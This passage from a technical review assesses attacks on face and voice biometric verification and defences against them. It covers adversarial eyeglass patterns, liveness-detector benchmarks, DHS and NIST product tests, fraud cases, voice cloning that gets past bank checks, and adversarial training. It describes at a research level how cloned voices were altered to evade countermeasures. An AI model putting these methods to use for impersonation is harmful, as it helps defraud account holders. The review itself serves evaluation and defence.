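All the spoofs so far show the matcher a copy of the victim. A computed pattern can instead make the matcher confuse two people who look nothing alike. The best-known example is the printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016). The researchers attacked networks that assign a photo to one of a fixed list of people, and used the gradient to compute a coloured pattern that fits within the frames.

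The pattern had to work after being printed and photographed. The search for it used several photos of the wearer, so that the pattern would keep working through small changes in pose. The search also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur, and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. When one male researcher wore such frames in the laboratory, a network usually classified him as the actress Milla Jovovich.

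These physical tests assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the network. The participants were volunteers in a laboratory, although Vassilev and colleagues describe people in glasses fooling face recognition "in high-security settings". The networks also chose among known people, whereas verification compares a face with one reference and requires the match to meet a strict threshold, so the success rates do not directly apply to verification.

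Liveness detection may correctly accept the wearer as a live person, so a simpler precaution is to have people take their glasses off. Manasa and colleagues asked their volunteers to do this to match real identity checks. Depth sensors are also vulnerable to computed attacks. *When AI Meets Wall Street* reports an optical attack on systems that measure a face by projecting a pattern of light onto it.

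### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar spoofs

A liveness detector learns from examples labelled live or spoof, and it can use anything that separates the two groups. If a dataset's creators filmed every spoof on one tablet in one office, the tablet's glare and the office lighting will predict the label as well as any real property of a screen. *DINOFAS* (2026) attributes poor performance on new data to networks mixing general signs of a spoof with traces of particular attacks and datasets, which it says the two-way label encourages.

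The standard test of how well a spoof detector handles unfamiliar data uses four public datasets. Researchers train the detector on three and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each dataset has been the test set. They usually report the half total error rate, which is the average of the share of spoofs accepted and the share of genuine samples rejected. Random guessing gives 50%. The best model in *DIME* (2026) had an average error of 5.4%, while several general-purpose image networks had between 15% and 17%.

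If the 5.4% rate applies to both kinds of error, the system rejects genuine users at more than five times the 1% rate that NIST allowed in its test. The four datasets are also fairly easy. They date from 2012 to 2017 and contain printed photos and replayed videos, but no masks or face swaps.

Zhang and colleagues set a harder test. They trained five detectors on a single large dataset, CelebA-Spoof, and tested them on 11 others. The table gives half total error rates in per cent, for the average and for four of the datasets:

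| Detector | Average of 11 | CASIA-MFSD (photos, videos) | OULU-NPU (photos, videos) | HKBU-MARs (masks) | HiFiMask (masks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTAF | 23.9 | 3.1 | 26.7 | 49.3 | 37.3 |
| ViT-L | 21.1 | 0.9 | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| FLIP | 18.7 | 4.9 | 20.6 | 17.3 | 28.3 |
| I-FAS | 11.3 | 1.1 | 14.9 | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| TAR-FAS | 7.5 | 0.0 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

ViTAF made few errors on CASIA-MFSD but did little better than guessing on one set of masks. The kind of spoof explains only part of the variation. CASIA-MFSD and OULU-NPU both contain photos and videos, yet every detector did much worse on OULU-NPU. A vendor could truthfully report a detector's results on either dataset.

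Zhang and colleagues' detector, TAR-FAS, is a language model that can process images. It makes an initial classification, then calls tools that zoom in, measure texture or analyse frequencies before giving its final one. On average it made about a third fewer errors than I-FAS, a language model without those tools. Its error rate on realistic masks was still 18%, which is far too high for a bank.

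Other researchers try to make the training data less predictable. Feng and colleagues added artificial print colours and moiré bands to some pictures and pasted patches of live faces into spoofs, so that a network had to judge each part of a picture separately. They then compared 15 pretrained image networks, and DINOv2 with Registers, which had learned from unlabelled pictures, gave the best results.

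The choice of threshold affects these comparisons. Feng and colleagues set it where the two error rates were equal on the test data, which an operator facing an unknown spoof cannot do. For the models it newly evaluated, *DIME* set the threshold using only data from the three training datasets. That is closer to real use, where a detector's scores can separate spoofs from live faces well and the detector can still fail because all the scores have shifted.

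### Independent tests of products

NIST wanted to know how algorithms would cope with spoofs they had not been tuned for, so it did not tell developers which ones it used. Afterwards, it named only the types that several developers could detect. The others show the limits of passive software more clearly than the photos and silicone masks do. The table gives the APCER of the best algorithm for each unnamed type when the algorithm rejected 1% of genuine pictures:

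| Unnamed spoof | Looking for impersonation | Looking for a hidden identity |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Type 5 | not tested | 0% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

These are the best results out of 82 algorithms for impersonation and 27 for hidden identities, and different algorithms lead in different rows. A buyer has to choose one algorithm without knowing which type of spoof attackers will use. To catch 99% of type 4 impersonations, even the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine pictures.

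When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the total outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. Many algorithms also made fewer errors with video than with a single picture. The test did not cover injected video, depth sensors, coloured light or prompted actions, so little can be concluded from it about services that use them.

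The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has also tested active systems. In its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, 661 volunteers took selfies, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks. Six active systems interacted with people in real time, and 15 passive ones analysed samples collected earlier. DHS wanted both APCER and BPCER below 3%.

Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but one system missed 88% of the photos and screens, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median miss rate for those attacks was 2%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type met the benchmark for the simplest class of attack, but only six did for the two more sophisticated classes.

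The active systems' main weakness was rejecting real people. Their rates of false rejection ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, so none met the 3% benchmark. These errors averaged 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system rejected no real people, perhaps because a passive check doesn't ask users to do anything they could get wrong.

DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally, with 6 active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the threshold for rejecting few genuine users, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. Of the active systems, three met the attack threshold and two met the user threshold. Only two of the 18 systems met every threshold. Paravision's passive system missed 1.7% of attacks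 and rejected fewer than 0.5% of users, while Idemia's active system missed 3.3% and rejected 4.8%.

Paravision's chief product officer took the results as evidence that passive detection is no longer the weaker option. That is fair for Paravision's own system, but the other 11 passive entrants all let through too many attacks. Another vendor, Aware, announced that its passive system had blocked every attack in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. Only Paravision's passive system met the threshold overall, so Aware's must have done worse on another class.

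A separate part of the rally tested matchers. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that, at the median, an impostor demographically similar to the victim was about 11 times as likely to match as a random one. If a random impostor matches once in 10,000 attempts, a similar one matches about once in 900, without using a spoof.

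### Documented cases

The largest published count of face spoofs against a real service is more than 80,000 attempts on ID.me in the second half of 2020. The count includes only attempts that the company noticed, and Vassilev and colleagues do not say how many succeeded. It is good evidence that people tried masks, deepfakes and pictures of others on a large scale, but a success rate cannot be calculated from it.

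The New Jersey unemployment fraud succeeded, though probably not by fooling face recognition. *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, 2023) states that the man filed at least 180 false claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, using identities bought or collected from the dark web. He sought more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, both higher than the $2.5 million in NIST's account.

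NIST also says he used various wigs to evade the face recognition system. But according to an affidavit quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam*, he presented himself the same way in at least 78 claims, whatever the victim's age or sex, with fake driving licences and photos of himself in a curly wig. About 68 of those 78 claims succeeded, according to FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig*.

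Judging from the affidavit, the document check probably failed, not the matcher. The system also let one face register under dozens of names. Comparing each new face with those already registered could have exposed this, but it would also have produced more false matches. ID.me's investigators eventually identified him and referred the case to law enforcement.

Other cases involve synthetic faces but no classifier. Firc and colleagues mention an employee who transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. This was fraud rather than an evasion attack, because the deepfake deceived a person. Vendors' growth figures are hard to interpret. iProov, which sells liveness detection, reported a 704% increase in face-swap attacks in 2023, but that figure depends on how few attacks there were before, how many customers iProov gained and which attacks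 its software had become able to detect. The increase may be worth investigating, but it does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

Facial age checks can also be spoofed. They estimate a person's age from a selfie and usually have no stored reference, so an attacker does not need to resemble a specific person. In July 2025, when the UK began enforcing age checks under its Online Safety Act, the magazine PC Gamer reported that users had passed the facial check on the chat service Discord by showing it a video-game character. The software had accepted a rendered face on a screen, which liveness detection is meant to prevent. Such reports are evidence that the trick worked for some people, but not of how many tried it and failed.

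## Spoofing voice verification

Cloning software can use a few minutes of the victim's speech, and sometimes a few seconds, to generate audio that passes the matcher. Most of the protection therefore comes from liveness detection, as it does for faces. Voice researchers call the matcher a verifier and liveness detection a countermeasure. The countermeasure looks for signs that the audio came from a machine or a loudspeaker.

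### From speech to a vector

A phone or computer records speech as a series of numbers, often 16,000 per second. The verifier divides the recording into overlapping frames of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each frame contains at different frequencies. A neural network turns these measurements into a description of each frame, then pools the descriptions, for example by taking their average and spread, into one vector called a voiceprint. A three-second recording and a thirty-second one therefore give voiceprints of the same length. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, describe a voiceprint as a mixture of physical traits, such as the shape of the vocal tract, and habits, such as accent and rhythm.

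As with faces, the verifier usually scores two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Many systems then correct the score, because some voices and noisy lines produce somewhat high scores against everyone. Suppose two recordings score 0.6. Against recordings of a set of strangers, the enrolled recording averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so 0.6 is 5 standard deviations above its average. The new recording averages 0.2 with the same standard deviation, so 0.6 is 4 above its average. The corrected score is the mean of the two, 4.5.

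*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024) used a verifier of this kind as the reference for a public contest on spoofed speech. The paper reports an equal error rate (EER) of 5% when impostors used their own voices, and a much higher one when they used spoofed voices. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine speakers the verifier rejects equals the share of impostors it accepts.

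A text-dependent check requires the same phrase every time, so one good recording of it is enough for a replay. A text-independent check accepts any words, so it can run in the background of an ordinary call. A text-prompted check requires a random phrase and uses speech-to-text software to confirm that the caller said it. Kassis and Hengartner say that both text-independent and text-prompted checks resist replay. For text-independent checks, this seems true only if something else determines the words, since a check that accepts any words would not reject an old recording for its content.

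### What each attack needs

A replay attack needs only a recording of the victim saying something the check will accept. Playing it through a loudspeaker adds traces of the loudspeaker, the second microphone and the room, but these vary widely. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), a summary of an earlier contest, reports that replay was difficult to detect in real rooms. An attacker who feeds a file directly into a call leaves no loudspeaker traces. A prompted phrase is a better defence than looking for these traces, because the attacker is unlikely to have a recording of it.

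Speech synthesis gets around the prompt by turning any text into speech in the victim's voice. In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner estimated that training a good model of one person's voice required about 15 minutes of recordings. Systems that copy a voice without being trained on it needed 5 seconds, but fooled human listeners only about half the time. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) write in *ASVspoof 5*, the full report on the contest, that a few seconds are now enough and that people can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from real recordings.

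Voice conversion changes the attacker's speech into the victim's voice but keeps the words and timing, so the attacker can read the prompt aloud. It also needs recordings of the victim. Unaided human mimicry is a much smaller threat, and Kassis and Hengartner consider verifiers robust to it.

In all these attacks, the attacker gets access to the telephone channel by placing a call. A banking app is harder to reach. Kassis and Hengartner assume that the attacker controls the software on a phone, can bypass its microphone and has obtained any PIN the app asks for.

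Small computed perturbations can also raise the verifier's score, even if the result doesn't sound like the victim. But most published attacks of this kind require full knowledge of the model or hundreds or thousands of queries, and an attacker has neither against a bank that blocks access after a few failures. Perturbations are more useful when an attacker adds them to a clone. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), earlier work from the University of Waterloo, reports black-box success rates of up to 93.57% with this approach. ASVspoof 5 included two computed filters. Malafide helps spoofed speech get past countermeasures, and Malacopula helps it get past the verifier. Adding Malacopula to the spoof that had been least effective against the reference verifier made it more dangerous.

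### How countermeasures recognise synthetic speech

Many speech generators produce a rough description of the sound and then use a vocoder to turn it into a waveform. This can leave faults that people do not notice, such as unnatural detail at some frequencies or silences that are too clean. Older countermeasures measure the spectrum in ways that bring out these faults and pass the measurements to a classifier. Others, such as RawNet2 and AASIST, take the waveform itself as input. A fixed bank of filters splits the waveform into frequency bands, and later layers of the network learn which patterns in those bands indicate a spoof.

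Most of the best recent countermeasures build on self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. These models train on large collections of unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of each recording, so they learn a lot about how real speech varies before they are trained on any labelled spoofs. Developers then add a small classifier and train it, usually along with the speech model, on genuine and spoofed examples.

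Both approaches can fail badly on new material. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) tested 15 detectors on 14 datasets. The table gives the EER in per cent for four of them. The In-the-Wild dataset contains real and fake speech of public figures, collected from social media and video sites. CodecFake contains speech generated with neural audio codecs.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | CodecFake |
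|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.59 | 49.00 | 40.67 | 49.75 |
| AASIST | 0.82 | 43.00 | 35.53 | 51.05 |
| XLSR+SLS (self-supervised) | 0.23 | 7.45 | 18.76 | 33.43 |
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.39 | 1.26 | 9.92 | 0.86 |

The first three detectors were trained only on ASVspoof 2019, so the first column shows their performance under familiar conditions. RawNet2 and AASIST did little better than guessing on In-the-Wild. Self-supervised learning helped a great deal on In-the-Wild but much less on CodecFake. Whispeak's training data may well have been broader.

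One reason for these failures is that each generator leaves its own traces. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained detectors on one speech generator at a time and found low error rates on that generator but inconsistent results on others. Detectors also rely on clues that have little to do with synthesis. When Kassis and Hengartner removed the silences from recordings, a detector designed to work without silences had an equal error rate (EER) of 24.34%, even when it was not under attack. They suspected its developers had removed silences less thoroughly than they did.

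Genuine speech can cause errors too. A neural codec, which compresses audio with a neural network, can leave traces like those of a vocoder. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) attributes its poor results on ASVspoof 5 to genuine recordings that had been through codecs, rather than to any particular attack. It states that only the genuine recordings had been compressed, but the organisers say they processed both genuine and spoofed recordings. Genuine speech may still have been difficult to classify, and training on speech from the same source as the test data halved the error. Adding simulated reverberation also increased error rates by about half for the three detectors that Dowerah and colleagues tested this way.

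### The ASVspoof challenges

The ASVspoof contests have shaped most of this research. Each edition gives participants labelled recordings to develop a countermeasure, then tests it on attacks they have not seen.

| Edition | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic and converted speech |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings |
| 2019 | Speech from deep neural networks, and a cost function covering countermeasure and verifier |
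| 2021 | Telephone and media compression, a separate deepfake task, and no matched training data |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Nearly 2,000 speakers using their own equipment, neural codecs and adversarial attacks |

The ASVspoof 5 organisers also made the spoofs harder to detect by asking contributors to test their cloned voices on surrogate verifiers and countermeasures and tune the cloning systems accordingly. Participants in the "closed" condition could train countermeasures only on the contest's data. The "open" condition allowed other data and pretrained speech models, as long as they did not overlap with the test material.

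The EER is easy to compare, but it treats both errors as equally serious and uses a threshold chosen after seeing the correct answers. ASVspoof 5 therefore ranked countermeasures by a detection cost function:

DCF = 1.90 · P(reject genuine) + P(accept spoof)

The weight assumes that spoofs make up 5% of the recordings and that accepting a spoof is penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine recording. This gives (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.90. The minimum DCF uses the best possible threshold, while the actual DCF uses one fixed in advance.

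From 2019, the main measure for the whole system was the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, which combines a contestant's countermeasure with the organisers' verifier. ASVspoof 5 still reported it but ranked complete systems by a newer version, a-DCF, which needs only one final score per attempt:

a-DCF = 1.58 · P(reject user) + 0.16 · P(accept stranger) + 0.84 · P(accept spoof)

A system that accepts everyone scores 1. A system that rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts 1% of strangers and 5% of spoofs scores 0.0316 + 0.0016 + 0.042, or about 0.075.

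The best countermeasure had an EER of 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one, compared with 29.12% for AASIST, the better of the two baselines. Among complete systems, the best a-DCF was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open one. Adding AASIST, which had done well in earlier contests, improved the reference verifier's a-DCF only from 0.69 to 0.68.

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech. It was among the easiest to detect in the open condition, where a version of the newer YourTTS was the hardest. An operator therefore can't assume that a countermeasure that detects recent clones will also detect older ones. Malafide made spoofs considerably harder to detect in the closed condition, and pretrained models reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

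The winning countermeasure in the open condition would have accepted every recording, including every spoof, at the preset threshold. Its scores ranged from 0 to 1, all above the threshold of −log(1.90), or about −0.64. A simple conversion of the scores largely fixes the problem. The third-placed system had an EER of 3.42% and also worked well at the preset threshold, so it would be the better choice if an operator had to use the scores as submitted.

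After the contest, Wang and colleagues tested four of the five best open systems on other data. Their equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5. On every other dataset the rates were above 10%, except for one system's 6.85% on In-the-Wild. They were between 10.4% and 12.3% even on spoofs from 2015. The systems had not learned a general way to recognise synthetic speech.

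### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors have improved quickly since then. In the September 2025 results from Dowerah and colleagues, Resemble AI's detector had an EER of 16.29% on ASVspoof 5 and Whispeak's had 9.92%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (November 2026), a vendor's paper, quotes leaderboard figures of 0.45% and 0.71% for newer models from the same companies, and 0.38% for the leader, Modulate's VELMA-2. Results across datasets are also much better. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy over the 14 datasets combined and 93.0% on the hardest.

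These detectors did not have to follow the contest's limits on training data, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 2.59% that won in 2024. The ASVspoof 5 attacks are also familiar, and an attacker can use a newer generator. Research systems still handle some attacks much worse than others, which an average hides. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, with 0.48% on the easiest attack and 7.74% on the same version of YourTTS that the contestants found difficult. For the combined verifier in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), the difficult attacks included MaryTTS and most of the adversarial attacks.

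Two contests in 2026 put more weight on unfamiliar conditions. In *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 33 teams on more than 100,000 utterances in several languages, with compression, noise and reverberation, and conclude that robust detection remains difficult. In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose a contest with a track for realistic conditions and unseen speech generators. Wang and colleagues want future ASVspoof editions to include more languages and to give more weight to whether a countermeasure works at a preset threshold.

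### The Waterloo study

In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner tested whether an attacker could defeat a complete voice check within the few attempts a bank allows. They started with cloned speech and altered the features that countermeasures use to recognise machine-generated speech, including silences and the balance of frequencies. The alterations took about four seconds per attempt and required no queries to the target.

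They tested 474 altered clones against 14 countermeasures and five verifiers, including Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial service for call centres. For each pair, they counted how many clones passed both components. They multiplied that share by 0.86, the average success rate against two speech-to-text services, to get P, the chance of passing all three checks in one try. The chance of at least one success in n tries is then

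1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

The table gives the results for five of the pairs, in per cent:

| Countermeasure and verifier | Unaltered clone, 3 tries | Unaltered clone, 6 tries | Altered clone, 3 tries | Altered clone, 6 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG, research verifier | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 99.0 |
| MCG, Amazon Voice ID | 1.9 | 3.8 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| AASIST, Amazon Voice ID | 2.6 | 5.1 | 30.2 | 51.3 |
| wav2vec, Amazon Voice ID | 4.4 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 16.5 |
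| LCNN, Amazon Voice ID | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The widely reported 99% success rate over six tries is for the weakest combinations. It is also a calculation, since nobody made six attempts in a row against a working service. It corresponds to about 54% for a single try, assuming that tries are independent. Kassis and Hengartner argue that an attacker can vary the cloning software and the recordings between tries. But repeated tries help much less if a system consistently accepts some victims' clones and rejects others'. In the extreme case, where the system always accepts or always rejects a given victim's clones, six tries would succeed no more often than one, about 54% of the time. The speech-to-text figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 25 recordings.

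Even the lowest success rate in the table, nearly 10% after six tries, would be too high for a bank that relied on voice alone. The study is also good evidence that countermeasures had learned superficial clues. Kassis and Hengartner tried several defences designed for their attack and found that a combination of them weakened the attack but did not stop it.

According to the University of Waterloo press release *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, the attack on Amazon Connect succeeded 10% of the time in one four-second attempt and over 40% of the time in under 30 seconds. These numbers fit Voice ID combined with AASIST-L, one of the academic countermeasures, for which the study calculated a 46% success rate after six tries. Voice ID's own verifier accepted 69% of the unaltered clones. After Kassis and Hengartner reported this, Amazon added a countermeasure, which the researchers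 did not test.

### What the telephone does to the evidence

Telephone networks commonly carry 8,000 samples per second, which is enough for frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. The network therefore removes a speech generator's errors above that limit before the countermeasure receives the audio. Compression and lost packets distort the remaining audio in both genuine and spoofed calls, and this distortion can also damage an attacker's alterations.

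Kassis and Hengartner sent their clones through a phone connection to find out which effect was stronger. Only eight of the 14 countermeasures were usable over the phone. The table gives the share of clones that four of them accepted in a single try, in per cent:

| Countermeasure | Unaltered, direct | Unaltered, phone | Altered, direct | Altered, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 1.9 | 11.0 | 65.8 | 32.5 |
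| Res2Net | 3.0 | 10.5 | 15.8 | 30.7 |
| AASIST | 2.3 | 8.7 | 24.9 | 26.5 |
| wav2vec | 1.9 | 1.5 | 11.6 | 6.0 |

In Kassis and Hengartner's tests, five of the eight countermeasures accepted more altered clones over the phone than directly, and three accepted fewer, although they describe the attack as less successful over the phone. All of the countermeasures except wav2vec, which its developers had designed for telephone audio, also accepted several times as many unaltered clones over the phone. If the countermeasures' settings were the same in both tests, the phone line usually helped the attacker.

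Newer countermeasures lose less accuracy on compressed calls. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* reports an equal error rate of 2.9% to 3.5% for ten kinds of compression and 4.5% for the most severe, which used telephone bandwidth. The type of attack affected the error rate more than the type of compression did.

### Bank voice checks in use

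In the best-known test of a real bank's voice check, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in the UK in February 2023. He made the clone with a free service from ElevenLabs, using about five minutes of speech he had recorded for the purpose, according to Vice's *How I broke into a bank account with an AI generated voice*. The bank's system rejected the clone several times before accepting a revised version. The voice check used a fixed phrase, "my voice is my password", and Cox also had to enter his date of birth. He could then see his balance and recent transactions.

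The test shows that the attack was possible with consumer software, but one customer's success after several failures is too little evidence to estimate a success rate. A criminal would also have needed suitable recordings of the victim. Lloyds told Vice that it was introducing countermeasures against synthetic voices, that it had seen no such fraud against its customers, and that phone-banking fraud had fallen since it introduced voice checks. The bank had an interest in saying so, but Cox also thought most customers were probably better off with the voice check, because synthetic-voice fraud was rare at the time and other fraud was common.

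Scams in which an imitation deceives a person, like the $25 million video call, do not attack a verifier. Dowerah and colleagues mention callers who imitated Italy's defence minister to persuade business leaders to pay supposed ransoms. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, cites FBI figures of 22,364 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That total covers AI-driven scams in general, not just cloned voices. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the bank Fideuram.

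The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Vice that it was concerned about data security and expected companies to follow the law whatever technology they used, but it did not advise against voice checks. NIST's login rules go further by banning voice comparison, but the ban covers only US government services.

Banks as a group have not followed. In 2023, TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo offered checks similar to the one at Lloyds. Bank of Ireland announced in 2024 that it would introduce voice biometrics as part of an upgrade costing more than €34 million, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. Interest continues partly because the alternatives are weak too. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, told KQED in *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that criminals can already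 get people's Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing" because AI had "fully defeated" it, according to Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). His warning is reasonable for voiceprint systems without a countermeasure but too sweeping for those with one, given how much the Waterloo results varied. In February 2026, the consumer blog Scamicide was still criticising banks for telling customers that voice verification is secure, and wrote that many banks still offered it (*Scam of the day*, 2026).

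## Training and certifying classifiers to resist evasion

The voice countermeasures in the Waterloo study relied on clues that an attacker could remove, and faint changes to pixels can similarly fool image networks. One remedy is to train the classifier on attacked inputs, or to build it so that developers can prove no small change to an input will alter its output. Researchers have worked on both methods mainly with photographs, where the size of a change is easy to define, so the results apply less directly to phishing pages and spoofed faces.

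### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss L low on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst permitted version of each example. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for instance all those that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

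1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with a few steps of projected gradient descent from a random starting point.
3. Give the altered images their original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch because examples that fooled the network may no longer fool it after its weights change. Under Danskin's theorem, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at the worst perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss fell steadily.

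Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method and allowed large perturbations, it learned to handle only the narrow range of perturbations that this method produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent ended up giving every image the same label.

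"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% on images altered by a 20-step gradient attack with full access to the network. Attacks computed on a surrogate were less effective. Accuracy was 64.2% when the surrogate was an independently trained copy of the robust network, and 86.0%, almost as high as with no attack, when it was an ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training may therefore protect a service with a secret model better than the 45.8% figure suggests, provided that attackers don't train a robust surrogate or send many queries.

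### Current results and their cost

Those 2017 scores are now out of date. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In its best-known test, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, may change each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, and succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after all four attacks.

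The leading network has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, and the newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The table gives the most robust network in each of the four tests that Bunzel examined, with accuracy in per cent:

| Images | Largest permitted change | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6 | 75.28 |
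| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80 | 62.12 |

All four come from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes a network that has already had adversarial training and suppresses small fluctuations in its internal features. In the first row, this raised the previous leader's robust accuracy from 73.71%. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reached 74.97% with a different network design, which also classified 95.76% of unaltered images correctly. That is arguably the better result for most purposes, since it is 0.3 points lower on attacked images but about 2 points higher on unaltered ones.

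Papers on robust networks seldom report how well an ordinary network does on the same task, so Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with published results for ordinary ones. When the two networks had exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. These figures are approximate because the ordinary networks came from different papers with different training recipes.

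The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 0.5% of unaltered images, while the leading robust network misclassifies 6.4%, about 13 times as many. Even if every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, the robust network makes fewer total errors only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. An operator may still prefer the robust network because a successful attack can do far more harm than an error on an unaltered image, but the choice is not obvious for a service that is rarely attacked.

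Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that the usual ten attack steps make each round of training take nine times as much computation. Robust networks need much more data too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of synthetic images on a smaller network, using an attack slightly weaker than AutoAttack. The network classified 56.9% of attacked images correctly when trained on real images alone, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training mixture was synthetic. Enlarging the network without training it for longer added less than one percentage point.

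Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that these methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human performance, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. They extrapolated a trend to about a billion times the computation of their largest training run and assumed that the methods would stay the same. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up is inefficient, but a poor forecast of what better methods could do.

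People tested on the attacked images classified only about 90% of them correctly, because some of the attacks change what the picture appears to show. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture labelled "horse" showed a horse. The test was small, but it suggests that 75% accuracy should be compared with about 90%, not 100%.

### Certificates from noisy copies

A high score on RobustBench means that four particular attacks failed, but a different attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original, whatever method the attacker uses.

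Randomised smoothing produces certificates by adding random noise. The classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds different noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and developers train the underlying network on noisy pictures so that it can cope. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority label cannot change within an L2 distance of

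R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

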